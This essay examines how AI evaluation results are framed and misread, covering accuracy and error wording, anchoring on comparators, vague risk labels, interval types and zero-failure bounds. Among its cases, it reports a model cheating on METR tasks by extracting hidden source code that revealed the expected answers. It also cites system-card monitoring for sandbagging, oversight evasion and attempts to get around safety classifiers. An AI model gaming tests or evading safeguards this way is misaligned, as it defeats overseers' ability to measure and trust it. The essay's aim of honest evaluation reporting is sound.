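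In Kim and Song's *The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance of artificial intelligence's suggestion* (2020), participants worked on a problem with help from an AI. Some learned that the AI had 80% accuracy, others learned that it had a 20% error rate, and a third group received no performance figure. The group with no figure accepted the AI's suggestion more readily than the other two. Kim and Song's *Communicating the Limitations of AI* (2023) found the same pattern for trust when 120 people chose items to help them survive in a desert.

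Later researchers disagree about whether the positive and negative wordings had different effects in the 2020 experiment. Hunsicker and colleagues write that people accepted more suggestions after the positive wording, while Vicente and Matute write that Kim and Song found no difference in either study. Kim and Song's abstracts report only that acceptance and trust were higher, without giving a figure. The 2023 experiment was too small to settle the matter because, with about 40 people per wording, it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a shift as large as the one Hunsicker and colleagues found.

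Kim and Song's results suggest that readers would trust a system more if its error rate were left out. Omitting the rate to avoid framing effects would therefore not be neutral if the system is wrong one time in five.

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute's first experiment shows how wording might affect people's use of an AI and how easy it is to overstate the evidence. They asked 175 university students to diagnose a fictional disease from images of tissue containing dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. The students first practised until they could diagnose the disease reliably.

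The students then classified 60 images with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was right about 50 of them. The ten it got wrong all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Afterwards, the students classified 25 more images without the AI. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute had rounded the true error rate from 16.7% to 20% to make the message simpler.

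The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of image that the AI always got wrong.

| Message about the AI | Students | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors afterwards, without it | Average guess at the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% … wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% … correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude in their abstract that emphasising the risk of error reduced people's tendency to follow bad advice more than emphasising accuracy did. The averages fit that conclusion, but the statistical tests don't establish it. In the second half of the AI-assisted phase, the group that read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the group with no figure (p = .022), but the group that read "80% correct" did not (p = .262). The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was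 not significant (p = .997). No two groups differed significantly in the first half of that phase or after the AI was switched off.

Over the whole AI-assisted phase, the error wording cut mistakes by about 16 points relative to no figure, and the accuracy wording cut them by about 9. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but this does not show that the error wording works better. A non-significant result does not mean the effect is zero, and chance can make one estimate significant and the other not, even if both wordings work equally well. Finding out whether they differ requires a test of the 7-point gap between them. A rough calculation from the published averages gives that gap a 95% interval from about −5 to 19 points, which includes zero.

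The p-value of .997 doesn't show that the wordings are equivalent either. It is so high partly because Vicente and Matute corrected for the many pairs of results they could compare. Without the correction, it would be about .42, and results with the accuracy wording would also have differed from those with no figure (p of about .015). The safest reading is that stating a rate probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show which wording helps more.

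Vicente and Matute suggest that 80% may have sounded accurate enough to rely on, and they cite research in which people often regarded that level of accuracy as high. Their participants' guesses make this explanation less convincing. Students who read "80% correct" guessed that the AI was wrong 35% of the time, while those who read "20% wrong" guessed 27%. If the accuracy wording had made the AI seem more reliable, the first group should have guessed the lower error rate. The group given no figure made the most accurate guess but followed bad advice most often.

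The students most needed to know that the AI failed on images with slightly more light cells than dark ones, but neither message included this. A warning to check those images would have let them know exactly when to ignore the AI.

In two further experiments, Vicente and Matute replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the second experiment, with 198 people, those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the images the AI got wrong, while those who did not read it misclassified about 30%. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the rates were 32% and 35%, which was not a significant difference. People working without AI misclassified only 4% of the same images, so the warning removed very little of the harm from bad advice.

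Vicente and Matute still conclude from the third experiment that the warning helped once the AI was turned off. People who had used the AI without the warning then made significantly more errors than those who had never used it, while people who had used it with the warning did not. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other, so this conclusion has the same weakness as the one about wording.

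### What an accuracy figure leaves out

"95% accurate" and "5% wrong" also combine different kinds of errors, a problem that rewording can't fix. How many of each kind to expect depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that contain the thing being detected.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill. An AI model finds 90% of the ill patients and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones. A useless program, for comparison, labels everyone "healthy".

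| | AI model | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found, out of 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Ill patients missed, out of 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy patients cleared, out of 9,900 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | 495 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.95% | 99% |

When 99% of patients are healthy, a program that misses every ill patient can be more accurate than one that detects some of them. A reviewer who compared only the accuracy figures would then choose the program that detects no illness.

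The model's 95% accuracy figure is also misleading about its alarms. The model raises 585 alarms, 90 for ill patients and 495 for healthy ones, so about 85% of them are false. A doctor who sees the figure could easily assume that 95% of the alarms are correct.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how many patients are ill, even if the model stays the same. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients were ill, the model would find 900 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so one alarm in three would be false. If half of the patients were ill, only about 5% of the alarms would be false. In all three cases, the model's accuracy is between 92% and 95%.

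A developer that tests its model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients can therefore report very few false alarms, and a hospital that buys the model can still find that most alarms are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a filter for malware requests. Suppose the filter has the same rates, catching 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are malicious, it will catch 90 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms.

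### Putting the rates into a summary

A summary of the medical model could avoid most of these problems in a few sentences:

> In a test on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom were ill, the model found 90 of the ill patients and missed 10. It cleared 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy patients and raised false alarms for the other 495. About 85% of its alarms were false. This share would be lower where the illness is more common.

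This version reports both successes and failures, gives each count with its total, and lists each kind of error separately. If the model can decline to answer, the summary should count those cases separately too. The same four counts also fit in a small table called a confusion matrix.

The evidence for giving both wordings is limited. The closest test is Sánchez Olszewski's experiment, in which some people saw a table showing the chances of success and failure side by side, in random order. They decided much as the others did, but there was no clear framing effect for the table to remove. Sánchez Olszewski also cites a 2018 study in which Kreiner and Gamliel weakened framing effects by drawing people's attention to the half of the information that the wording left out. That supports the idea behind giving both wordings, although readers may not look at the second figure.

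Counts probably make rates easier to understand, but they don't seem to prevent framing effects. Hunsicker and colleagues gave every participant counts as well as percentages, explaining, for example, that an 85% accuracy rate means 85 correct predictions in 100 cases. The accuracy wording still raised trust. No participant saw percentages alone, so the study can't show whether the counts reduced the effect.

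None of these researchers tested whether reporting missed cases and false alarms separately leads to better decisions. Vicente and Matute varied which kind of mistake their AI made and found no clear effect on whether people followed it. But they did not tell participants the rate of each kind, and their participants were not doctors and faced no consequences for missing a sick patient. The argument for separate figures is based on arithmetic, since a reader cannot work out from "95% accurate" that the model missed 10 of the 100 patients who were ill.

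## Adding comparisons, thresholds and first impressions

A reviewer who reads that a model completed 36% of a set of hacking tasks still has to decide whether that is a lot. Most summaries help by adding a comparison, such as the previous model's score, which can also anchor the reviewer's judgment.

### How anchors work

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65 and spun it in front of each participant. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

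Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for anchoring. Suppose a brochure for a coding assistant opens with an industry average of 30 security flaws per 1,000 code changes, and a buyer has to guess the assistant's own rate. In the first explanation, insufficient adjustment, the buyer starts at 30, moves down until the number seems believable, and stops too soon. In the second, selective recall, the buyer considers whether the rate could be 30, which brings to mind bad AI-written code they have seen, and bases the guess on those examples. Both processes could operate at once, but they suggest different remedies. A buyer who adjusts too little should move further from 30, while one who recalls selectively should look for evidence against the anchor.

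Anchoring has a large effect on average. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, estimates it at 0.825 standard deviations (95% interval 0.765 to 0.884) and finds that it stays large after correcting for the many unpublished null results. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a person who sees a high anchor gives a higher answer than a person who sees a low one about 72% of the time. But results vary between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

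Some kinds of anchoring look much weaker than others. In the wheel experiment, participants had to compare the number with the quantity they were estimating. Other researchers have claimed that a number can influence people who just happen to see it nearby. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds that these incidental anchors have reduced effects or none. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on the academic blog Replication Index, reaches the same conclusion, citing a 2020 meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues. *Anchoring in economics* pools 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, and finds a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies reported.

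This suggests that writers of evaluation summaries have more reason to worry about the comparison scores they include than about incidental numbers. A reviewer is unlikely to rate a model differently because its results are on page 65. A predecessor's score is more likely to affect the rating, because the writer includes it for comparison.

### Judges and estate agents

Experts are also susceptible to anchoring. In a study by Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience gave sentences that moved towards the prosecutor's demand, according to the chapter *Anchoring effect*. A later meta-analysis, summarised by Palo Alto University, also found anchoring in legal decisions, although its strength seemed to depend on the situation.

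Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found something similar among estate agents in 1987. The agents toured a house and read an information packet in which the researchers had varied the asking price. Agents who saw a higher asking price tended to value the house more highly, but few said they had relied on the asking price. If reviewers of AI systems are equally unaware, asking them whether a comparator swayed them won't reveal much.

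These experiments don't fully separate steering from sensible use of information. A prosecutor's demand may reflect how serious the case is, and a seller's asking price may reflect some knowledge of the house.

Organisations have no good way to identify people who are prone to anchoring and keep them off a review committee. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 estimates and concluded that existing measures of a person's susceptibility are unreliable.

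### Researchers who saw the wrong result first

A reviewer may form a view from a preliminary result and then receive a correction. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of this situation. The participants were 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, who had all published in the previous five years. Each met an experimenter on a video call and reviewed the same invented paper, about software that flags untrustworthy products on shopping sites.

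The paper's main result was in an animated figure. The control group saw the working animation, whose final frame showed a rating of 2.63 on a five-point scale, compared with a baseline of 2.21. The other group saw only the first frame, where the rating was just 2.23. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter acted surprised that they had not seen an animation and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the full result and could revise their reviews.

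Liu and colleagues blamed a technical fault so that reviewers would have no reason to punish the paper's authors for a mistake. They also told everyone the study was about new kinds of media in papers, and no reviewer guessed its real purpose.

Liu and colleagues compared the groups using a statistic called A. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer from the control group gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the group that saw the weak result first, counting a tie as half. An A of 0.5 means that neither group tended to score higher, and anchoring on the weak result would push A above 0.5.

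| Score | Weak result first, original score | Weak result first, revised score | Control group | A before revision (95% interval) | A after revision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, 1 to 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.64 (0.54 to 0.73) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.59) |
| Overall, 1 to 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.59 (0.48 to 0.69) | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.61) |

The "evaluation" score measured how well the paper's evidence supported its conclusions. The weak figure lowered this score at first (p = .0096), but after the correction the two groups gave nearly the same scores (p = .61). The overall score showed the same pattern less clearly (p = .058 before the correction and p = .61 after).

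Of the 54 reviewers who got the correction, 28 changed none of their scores. Stubbornness is a doubtful explanation, because reviewers in the control group, who had seen the right figure all along, rated the paper only slightly higher overall.

But the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Liu and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the overall score, but the scores varied more than they expected. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. The weak figure had lowered the overall score by only 0.52 points. If no reviewer had raised an overall score after the correction, the trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

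The evaluation score gives firmer evidence that reviewers updated. But even at the upper end of the interval for A, 0.59, roughly two-thirds of the original difference would remain. Liu and colleagues also added this comparison after registering their plan, which covered only the overall score and a different statistic.

Among reviewers who were confident in their assessment, those who had seen the weak result first ended up with the same average overall score as the control group, 6.00. Among less confident reviewers, those who had seen the weak result first averaged 5.62 after revising, compared with 6.15 in the control group. This exploratory result deserves a follow-up, but with 13 less confident reviewers in each group, the gap could easily be chance.

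### Users who were told they had a different model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied first impressions that nobody corrected. They recruited 162 people in the US through a paid research site and gave each one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. A web page introduced the model by name, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity and a comparison with others in its family. The page was accurate for a third of the participants. For another third, it described a better model than the one they would use, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. For the rest, it described a worse model.

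The participants used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Before and after the tasks, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7.

| What the page did | Usefulness and ease, before use | Intelligence, before use | Change after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated the model | 4.21 | 5.46 | Both ratings fell |
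| Described it accurately | 4.05 | 5.33 | Both fell slightly |
| Understated the model | 3.96 | 4.79 | Both rose |

Before use, the groups that read overstated and understated descriptions differed significantly in their ratings of both usefulness (p = .029) and intelligence (p = .0009). Morabito and colleagues did not correct these p-values for the extra chance of a false positive when running many tests. They argue that finding the same pattern on two separate scales is enough protection. With a simple correction for the six comparisons they made between groups before use, the difference in intelligence ratings would still be significant (p of about .005), but the difference in usefulness ratings would not (p of about .17).

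It is also unclear what the pre-use ratings measured. According to the paper's description of the procedure, they were collected before the introductory page was shown. If so, the page could not have affected them. But the rest of the paper implies that they were collected afterwards, so the description may simply be an error.

Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but "did not fully close", and they conclude that first impressions persist. They did not test the remaining gap or report the group averages after use that a reader would need to test it.

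Morabito and colleagues found that the more a page had oversold a model, the further the model's ratings fell. This doesn't show whether the page still influenced people, because inflated ratings would also have fallen, and deflated ones risen, if people had forgotten the page completely and judged the model only on its work.

Comparing the groups' raw ratings after use would also mislead, because the groups did not use equally good models. Of the 54 people whose page overstated the model, 36 had one from the weakest tier and none had one from the strongest. Among people whose page understated the model, 36 had one from the strongest tier and none had one from the weakest. Morabito and colleagues could run a better test with their existing data by comparing the final ratings of people who used the same model after reading different pages.

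The description had no clear effect on the quality of what people produced. GPT-5 graded the results, and people with a model one tier higher scored 0.44 standard deviations better (p = .0006). Each step from an understated to an accurate to an overstated description was associated with a rise of 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = .276). A rough 95% interval for that rise is −0.1 to 0.4, so a moderate effect remains possible. The grades were also noisy, since GPT-5's agreement with human raters was about as weak as the raters' agreement with one another (correlations of about 0.3).

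Quality didn't clearly predict how people's opinions changed either. People thought better of a model after using it if it met their expectations or they became more confident working with it. If a reviewer reads a glowing summary before trying a model, their rating may therefore reflect disappointment as much as the model's quality.

### Other descriptions of AI systems

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, held the system's output constant, which makes their result easier to interpret. Forty-two students took part in a practice job interview and returned days later to read feedback they thought came from an AI. Researchers had actually scored the interviews by hand. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a "basic" model from 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta had built an "advanced" model and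 trained it on 63 million news articles.

Students who read about the advanced model gave themselves scores closer to the AI's (p = .007). They were also more likely to have shifted their earlier ratings, made without the AI, towards its scores (p = .004), and more willing to apply its feedback in future interviews (p = .044). Their trust in the system was not significantly higher (p = .269). Chu and colleagues compared the groups on six measures without correcting for the number of tests, and only the first two results would remain significant after a simple correction.

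A model that Meta trained on 63 million articles is probably better than a class project, so the students, as novices with little else to go on, may have been reasonable to defer to it more. The two descriptions were not equivalent summaries, but the experiment does show that a developer's name and the size of a training set can make people follow advice that is no better.

Vaguer descriptions seem to have less effect. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) asked 280 Italians to read either a history of AI, an account of AI's technical abilities or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then rated imaginary AI tools for medicine, insurance and relationships. Neither AI text raised trust significantly compared with the recipe. The tool's purpose mattered far more, and people trusted insurance tools most and relationship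 tools least. The texts gave no results for the tools being rated, so they were more like the opening paragraphs of a system card than its scores.

### Why corrected reviewers and uncorrected users might differ

Liu and colleagues found no clear effect of first impressions on reviewers, while Morabito and colleagues say that a first impression lasted among users. These results may not conflict. The reviewer trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the user study didn't test whether its effect remained at the end.

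If the contrast is real, the correction is the most likely reason. Liu's reviewers learned that the weak figure was a mistake, saw the correct one and were explicitly invited to change their scores. Morabito's participants did not learn that the page was false until the study had ended. Until then, those who believed they were using GPT-5 had good reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

The evidence also differed. Reviewers of the paper could see how far the new result was from the old one. People judging a chatbot's intelligence from a few acronyms it had written had no comparable number, so its reputation could influence them more. Expertise may also have helped the reviewers, who were researchers judging research, though the examples of experienced judges and estate agents suggest that expertise is not a reliable protection.

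A developer that finds a mistake in a summary could follow the trial's procedure by replacing the wrong figure, saying plainly that it was wrong, and asking every reviewer to score the system again. Just issuing an updated file with a new date gives reviewers much less of a prompt to reconsider.

### One score, several verdicts

A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and passes on its actions. For example, on a test of unfamiliar puzzles, all solvable by humans, a model might score 60% with the standard harness and 95% with one that its developer built to help it keep track of what it has already tried.

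Beside the human score of 100%, the model's 95% with software built around its strengths looks close to parity, while its 60% with the standard harness looks like a substantial gap. If other developers report results with the standard harness, 60% is the right score to compare with theirs. A buyer can use the 95% to see what the model can do with custom software, but a rival might also improve with software built for it. A summary that printed 95% beside a rival's score on the standard harness could lead readers to credit the model with a lead that came from the harness.

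The choice of comparison matters even when there is only one score. Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 tasks that involve breaking into computer networks, and the model completes 36.

| Comparator | Its figure | What a reviewer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 12 | The ability to hack has tripled, so hold the release |
| Human specialists | 70 | The model is about half as good as an expert, so there is little to fear |
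| Limit for release without extra safeguards | 40 | The model is under the limit, so approve it |

A writer could pick any one of these rows without saying anything false, and a reviewer who saw only that row wouldn't know what the others showed. None of the experiments described above gave reviewers a single score and varied only what it was compared with, so it is unknown how often the choice of row would change a committee's decision.

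Each comparison also depends on how the other number was produced. Suppose the new model had ten attempts at each task and the old model had one. If the developer reruns the old model with ten attempts and it completes 30 tasks, then most of the apparent tripling in ability came from the extra attempts.

The human figure needs the same scrutiny. If the specialists had eight hours per task and the model took ten minutes, "half as good as an expert" could understate the danger, because an attacker could run hundreds of copies at once. A score of 36 is also close enough to the limit of 40 that the difference could be due to chance, which is a reason to print an interval around the score.

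### Choosing the comparators

A developer can remove much of the temptation to pick flattering comparisons and thresholds by choosing them before the test and recording them with the primary outcome. The record should specify which earlier model counts as the predecessor, who the human experts are and what score would trigger extra safeguards. Without this record, a developer that sees a score of 36 can then set the limit at 40, or go back two models for a predecessor that makes the result look better.

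The summary should then show all of the chosen comparators together, including the unfavourable ones. For each comparator, the writer needs to check that these conditions match those for the new model, or state the difference beside the number:

- the version of the test and the tasks included
- the harness, the tools and any safety filters
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is the best or the average
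- the time and money allowed for each task
- the method of grading

For the hacking test, the result might read:

> The model completed 36 of 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Before the test, we set 40 as the limit for release without extra safeguards. The previous model completed 30 under the same conditions. Human specialists completed 70, with one attempt and up to eight hours per task.

This version puts the limit first because the committee has to decide whether the model needs extra safeguards. A buyer choosing between two products might want the rival's score first instead. Whichever comes first could become an anchor, and none of the studies above tested whether showing several comparators reduces the influence of any one of them. Showing several does let a reviewer notice when they support different conclusions. Reviewers can also guard against anchoring by writing down what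 score they would accept before they open the summary.

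## Expressing uncertainty and levels of risk

In the last example, the model completed 36 of 100 hacking tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 27% to 46%, which includes the release limit of 40%. A committee that reads only "36%" doesn't learn that the true rate could be above the limit. If the summary says only "moderate hacking ability", the committee doesn't learn the score either.

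### How people read "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives probability words fixed meanings in its reports. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words as the panel intends. The researchers asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate what probability the panel meant in each.

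One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the panel's numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

| Term | Panel's meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
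| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme words as closer to 50% than the panel had defined them, and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The separate table of definitions helped only slightly. Printing the range in the sentence helped more, but the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions fell only from 53% to 41%. The comparison was not fully randomised, because the first 79 participants could be assigned only to the two groups without printed ranges.

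*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in a later survey of 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, readers interpreted the probability words as too close to 50%. Putting numbers beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the definitions and made them more alike across languages.

Budescu thinks the definitions are part of the problem, since the panel's "very likely" and "very unlikely" are more extreme than most people's. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, therefore derived new ranges from how Americans used the words. About 40% of Australian and British interpretations fitted these ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's. Part of this improvement may be simply because wider ranges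 include more answers. Wide ranges are also of little use for catastrophic risks, where a reviewer may need to distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

### "Very low" risk in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". The company uses "alignment risk" to mean the chance that its models' misaligned actions substantially enable significantly harmful outcomes. Neither the card's executive summary nor its section on alignment risk gives a probability or a time period for "very low".

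A risk statement can be vague about the event as well as its probability. Budescu and colleagues found that readers interpreted "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Other differences between the sentences could explain this, but the researchers advise writers to define the event as precisely as possible before giving its probability. Two reviewers who agree on what "very low" means may still disagree about which outcomes are "significantly harmful".

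The label also stayed the same when the risk went up. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe "very low but not negligible". Anthropic says the later Mythos Preview posed a higher risk than its predecessors, but it still rated the risk "very low". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes the same rating for that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic discloses each rise beside the label, but a briefing that included only the label would omit it.

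The label can also change without any change in the risk. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the risk rating in the executive summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. A committee that had read only the summary before then would have seen the wrong rating. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the card for Opus 4.8 that catastrophic risks "remain low". This doesn't contradict the "very low" alignment rating, because catastrophic risks also include chemical and biological ones, but a hurried reader could easily think it does.

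Suppose a later card rated alignment risk "low" instead of "very low". A reviewer could infer that Anthropic probably thought the risk had risen, if the rating covered the same outcomes and the body of the card agreed with the summary. But the reviewer couldn't tell whether the risk had risen from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.1% to 5%.

Anthropic could give a range for the probability of such an event, though it might reply that nobody can defend a precise figure. The climate panel had a similar reason for using words, since its experts disagreed and some sources of uncertainty were hard to measure. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that two Indian contributors to the panel's reports disagreed about the proposal to add numbers. A committee that read "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would see that the developer was very uncertain but didn't mean 1 in 10.

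### What the error bars show

A range can also mislead if readers mistake what it describes. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know an average, while a prediction interval shows how much individual outcomes vary. Confidence intervals shrink as researchers collect more data, because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. Prediction intervals don't shrink in the same way, because individual outcomes still vary no matter how many researchers observe.

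*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested how much this choice matters. The 2,400 participants, recruited online, imagined a contest in which whoever slid a boulder farther across ice would win 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only about 57% of the time.

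Each participant saw one of two charts based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. One showed confidence intervals, which reached only about one metre either side of the averages, so the boulders looked clearly different. The other showed prediction intervals, which reached 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely. The charts are equivalent summaries because a reader who knew the sample size could convert one into the other, but few people would do the calculation.

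People who saw confidence intervals offered an average of 80 Ice Dollars for the special boulder, compared with 50 among those who saw prediction intervals. The first group put its chance of winning at 86%, and the second at 67%. Both groups were too optimistic, since someone who only wanted to maximise expected winnings would have paid 17.5. Adding a written explanation of the other interval brought the average offers closer together, to 72 and 54.

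In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues added a boulder with a larger advantage, which would win 76% of the time. People who saw prediction intervals judged its chances about right, while those who saw confidence intervals still overestimated them. Confidence intervals also made readers less sensitive to the size of the advantage. Their average estimate of the chance of winning was only 3 percentage points higher for the stronger boulder than for the weaker one, compared with 10 points higher among people who saw prediction intervals.

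*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, a follow-up by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, describes three more preregistered, randomised experiments. It again reports sizeable misperceptions and concludes that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. It is not an independent replication, because two of the researchers also worked on the earlier study.

Confidence intervals are still the right choice for some decisions. A hospital group that will use a diagnostic tool on a million patients may care mostly about its average accuracy. A programmer choosing a coding assistant cares more about the next task, and a safety reviewer needs to know how badly a single run can go. A narrow interval around a good average can falsely reassure the programmer and the safety reviewer, because it doesn't show how much individual results vary.

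The Opus 5 card includes a good example of a labelled interval. On Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, the model scores 162.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3. The card describes this as nominally the company's highest score but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. According to the caption, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, so the interval shows how much the score depends on which benchmarks are included.

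That detail lets a reader check what "95%" means. For a simple average, these recalculations vary only about half as much as results from fresh sets of benchmarks would. Unless Anthropic adjusted for this, its interval may be too narrow for an ordinary confidence interval.

### One model, three time horizons

Even a correctly labelled interval can leave out the largest source of uncertainty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon". This is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

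| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the cheated tasks has a drawback. The model didn't do these tasks as instructed, but marking them as failures may understate what it could have done honestly. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper end of the second interval exceeds five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

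The interval for the standard method, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other estimates. It covers the uncertainty that remains after METR decides how to score cheating, and that decision changes the estimate far more. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, a review of research practice, explains that an ordinary confidence interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of analysis. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* describes a project that produced 1,253 different statistical models of one dataset. Small decisions about the analysis added up to large differences in the results, and more expert researchers did not agree more closely.

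A summary that gave only one of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol could change the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. A reviewer can see that this conclusion depends partly on the developer's own evidence. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, but says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review.

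### No failures in 50 trials

Suppose testers run a model 50 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in a row is (1 − p)^50. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.8%. At that rate, a model handling 100,000 requests a day would fail about 5,800 times.

A short test can easily miss a problem. The model in the malware example complied with 3% of requests, so it would have a 22% chance of refusing all 50 requests in a test. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

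Writers can describe a clean record in several ways that sound alike.

| Phrase | What must be true | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "No failures observed in 50 trials" | Someone ran 50 trials and found no failure | The failure rate is probably below about 6% |
| "No evidence of failure" | Nobody has found a failure, perhaps because nobody looked | Almost nothing without details of the search |
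| "Evidence of a low failure rate" | The upper bound is below a stated limit | The rate is probably below that limit |

A test with no failures can also be weaker evidence of safety than a much larger test with a few. Two failures in 3,000 trials put an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate, while no failures in 50 trials put it at 6%. Similarly, the finding of "no significant difference" in the laboratory trial with novices did not rule out that language models had more than doubled the success rate.

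The executive summary for Opus 5 says that monitoring "surfaced no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.) The summary doesn't give the number of completions monitored or the share of such behaviour that the monitor would catch. It does say that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate is more informative, but a reader still needs the total number of completions to work out how many attempts there were.

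The 6% bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound doubles to about 12%. The trials must be independent too, so ten prompts repeated five times each may provide much less information than 50 different prompts.

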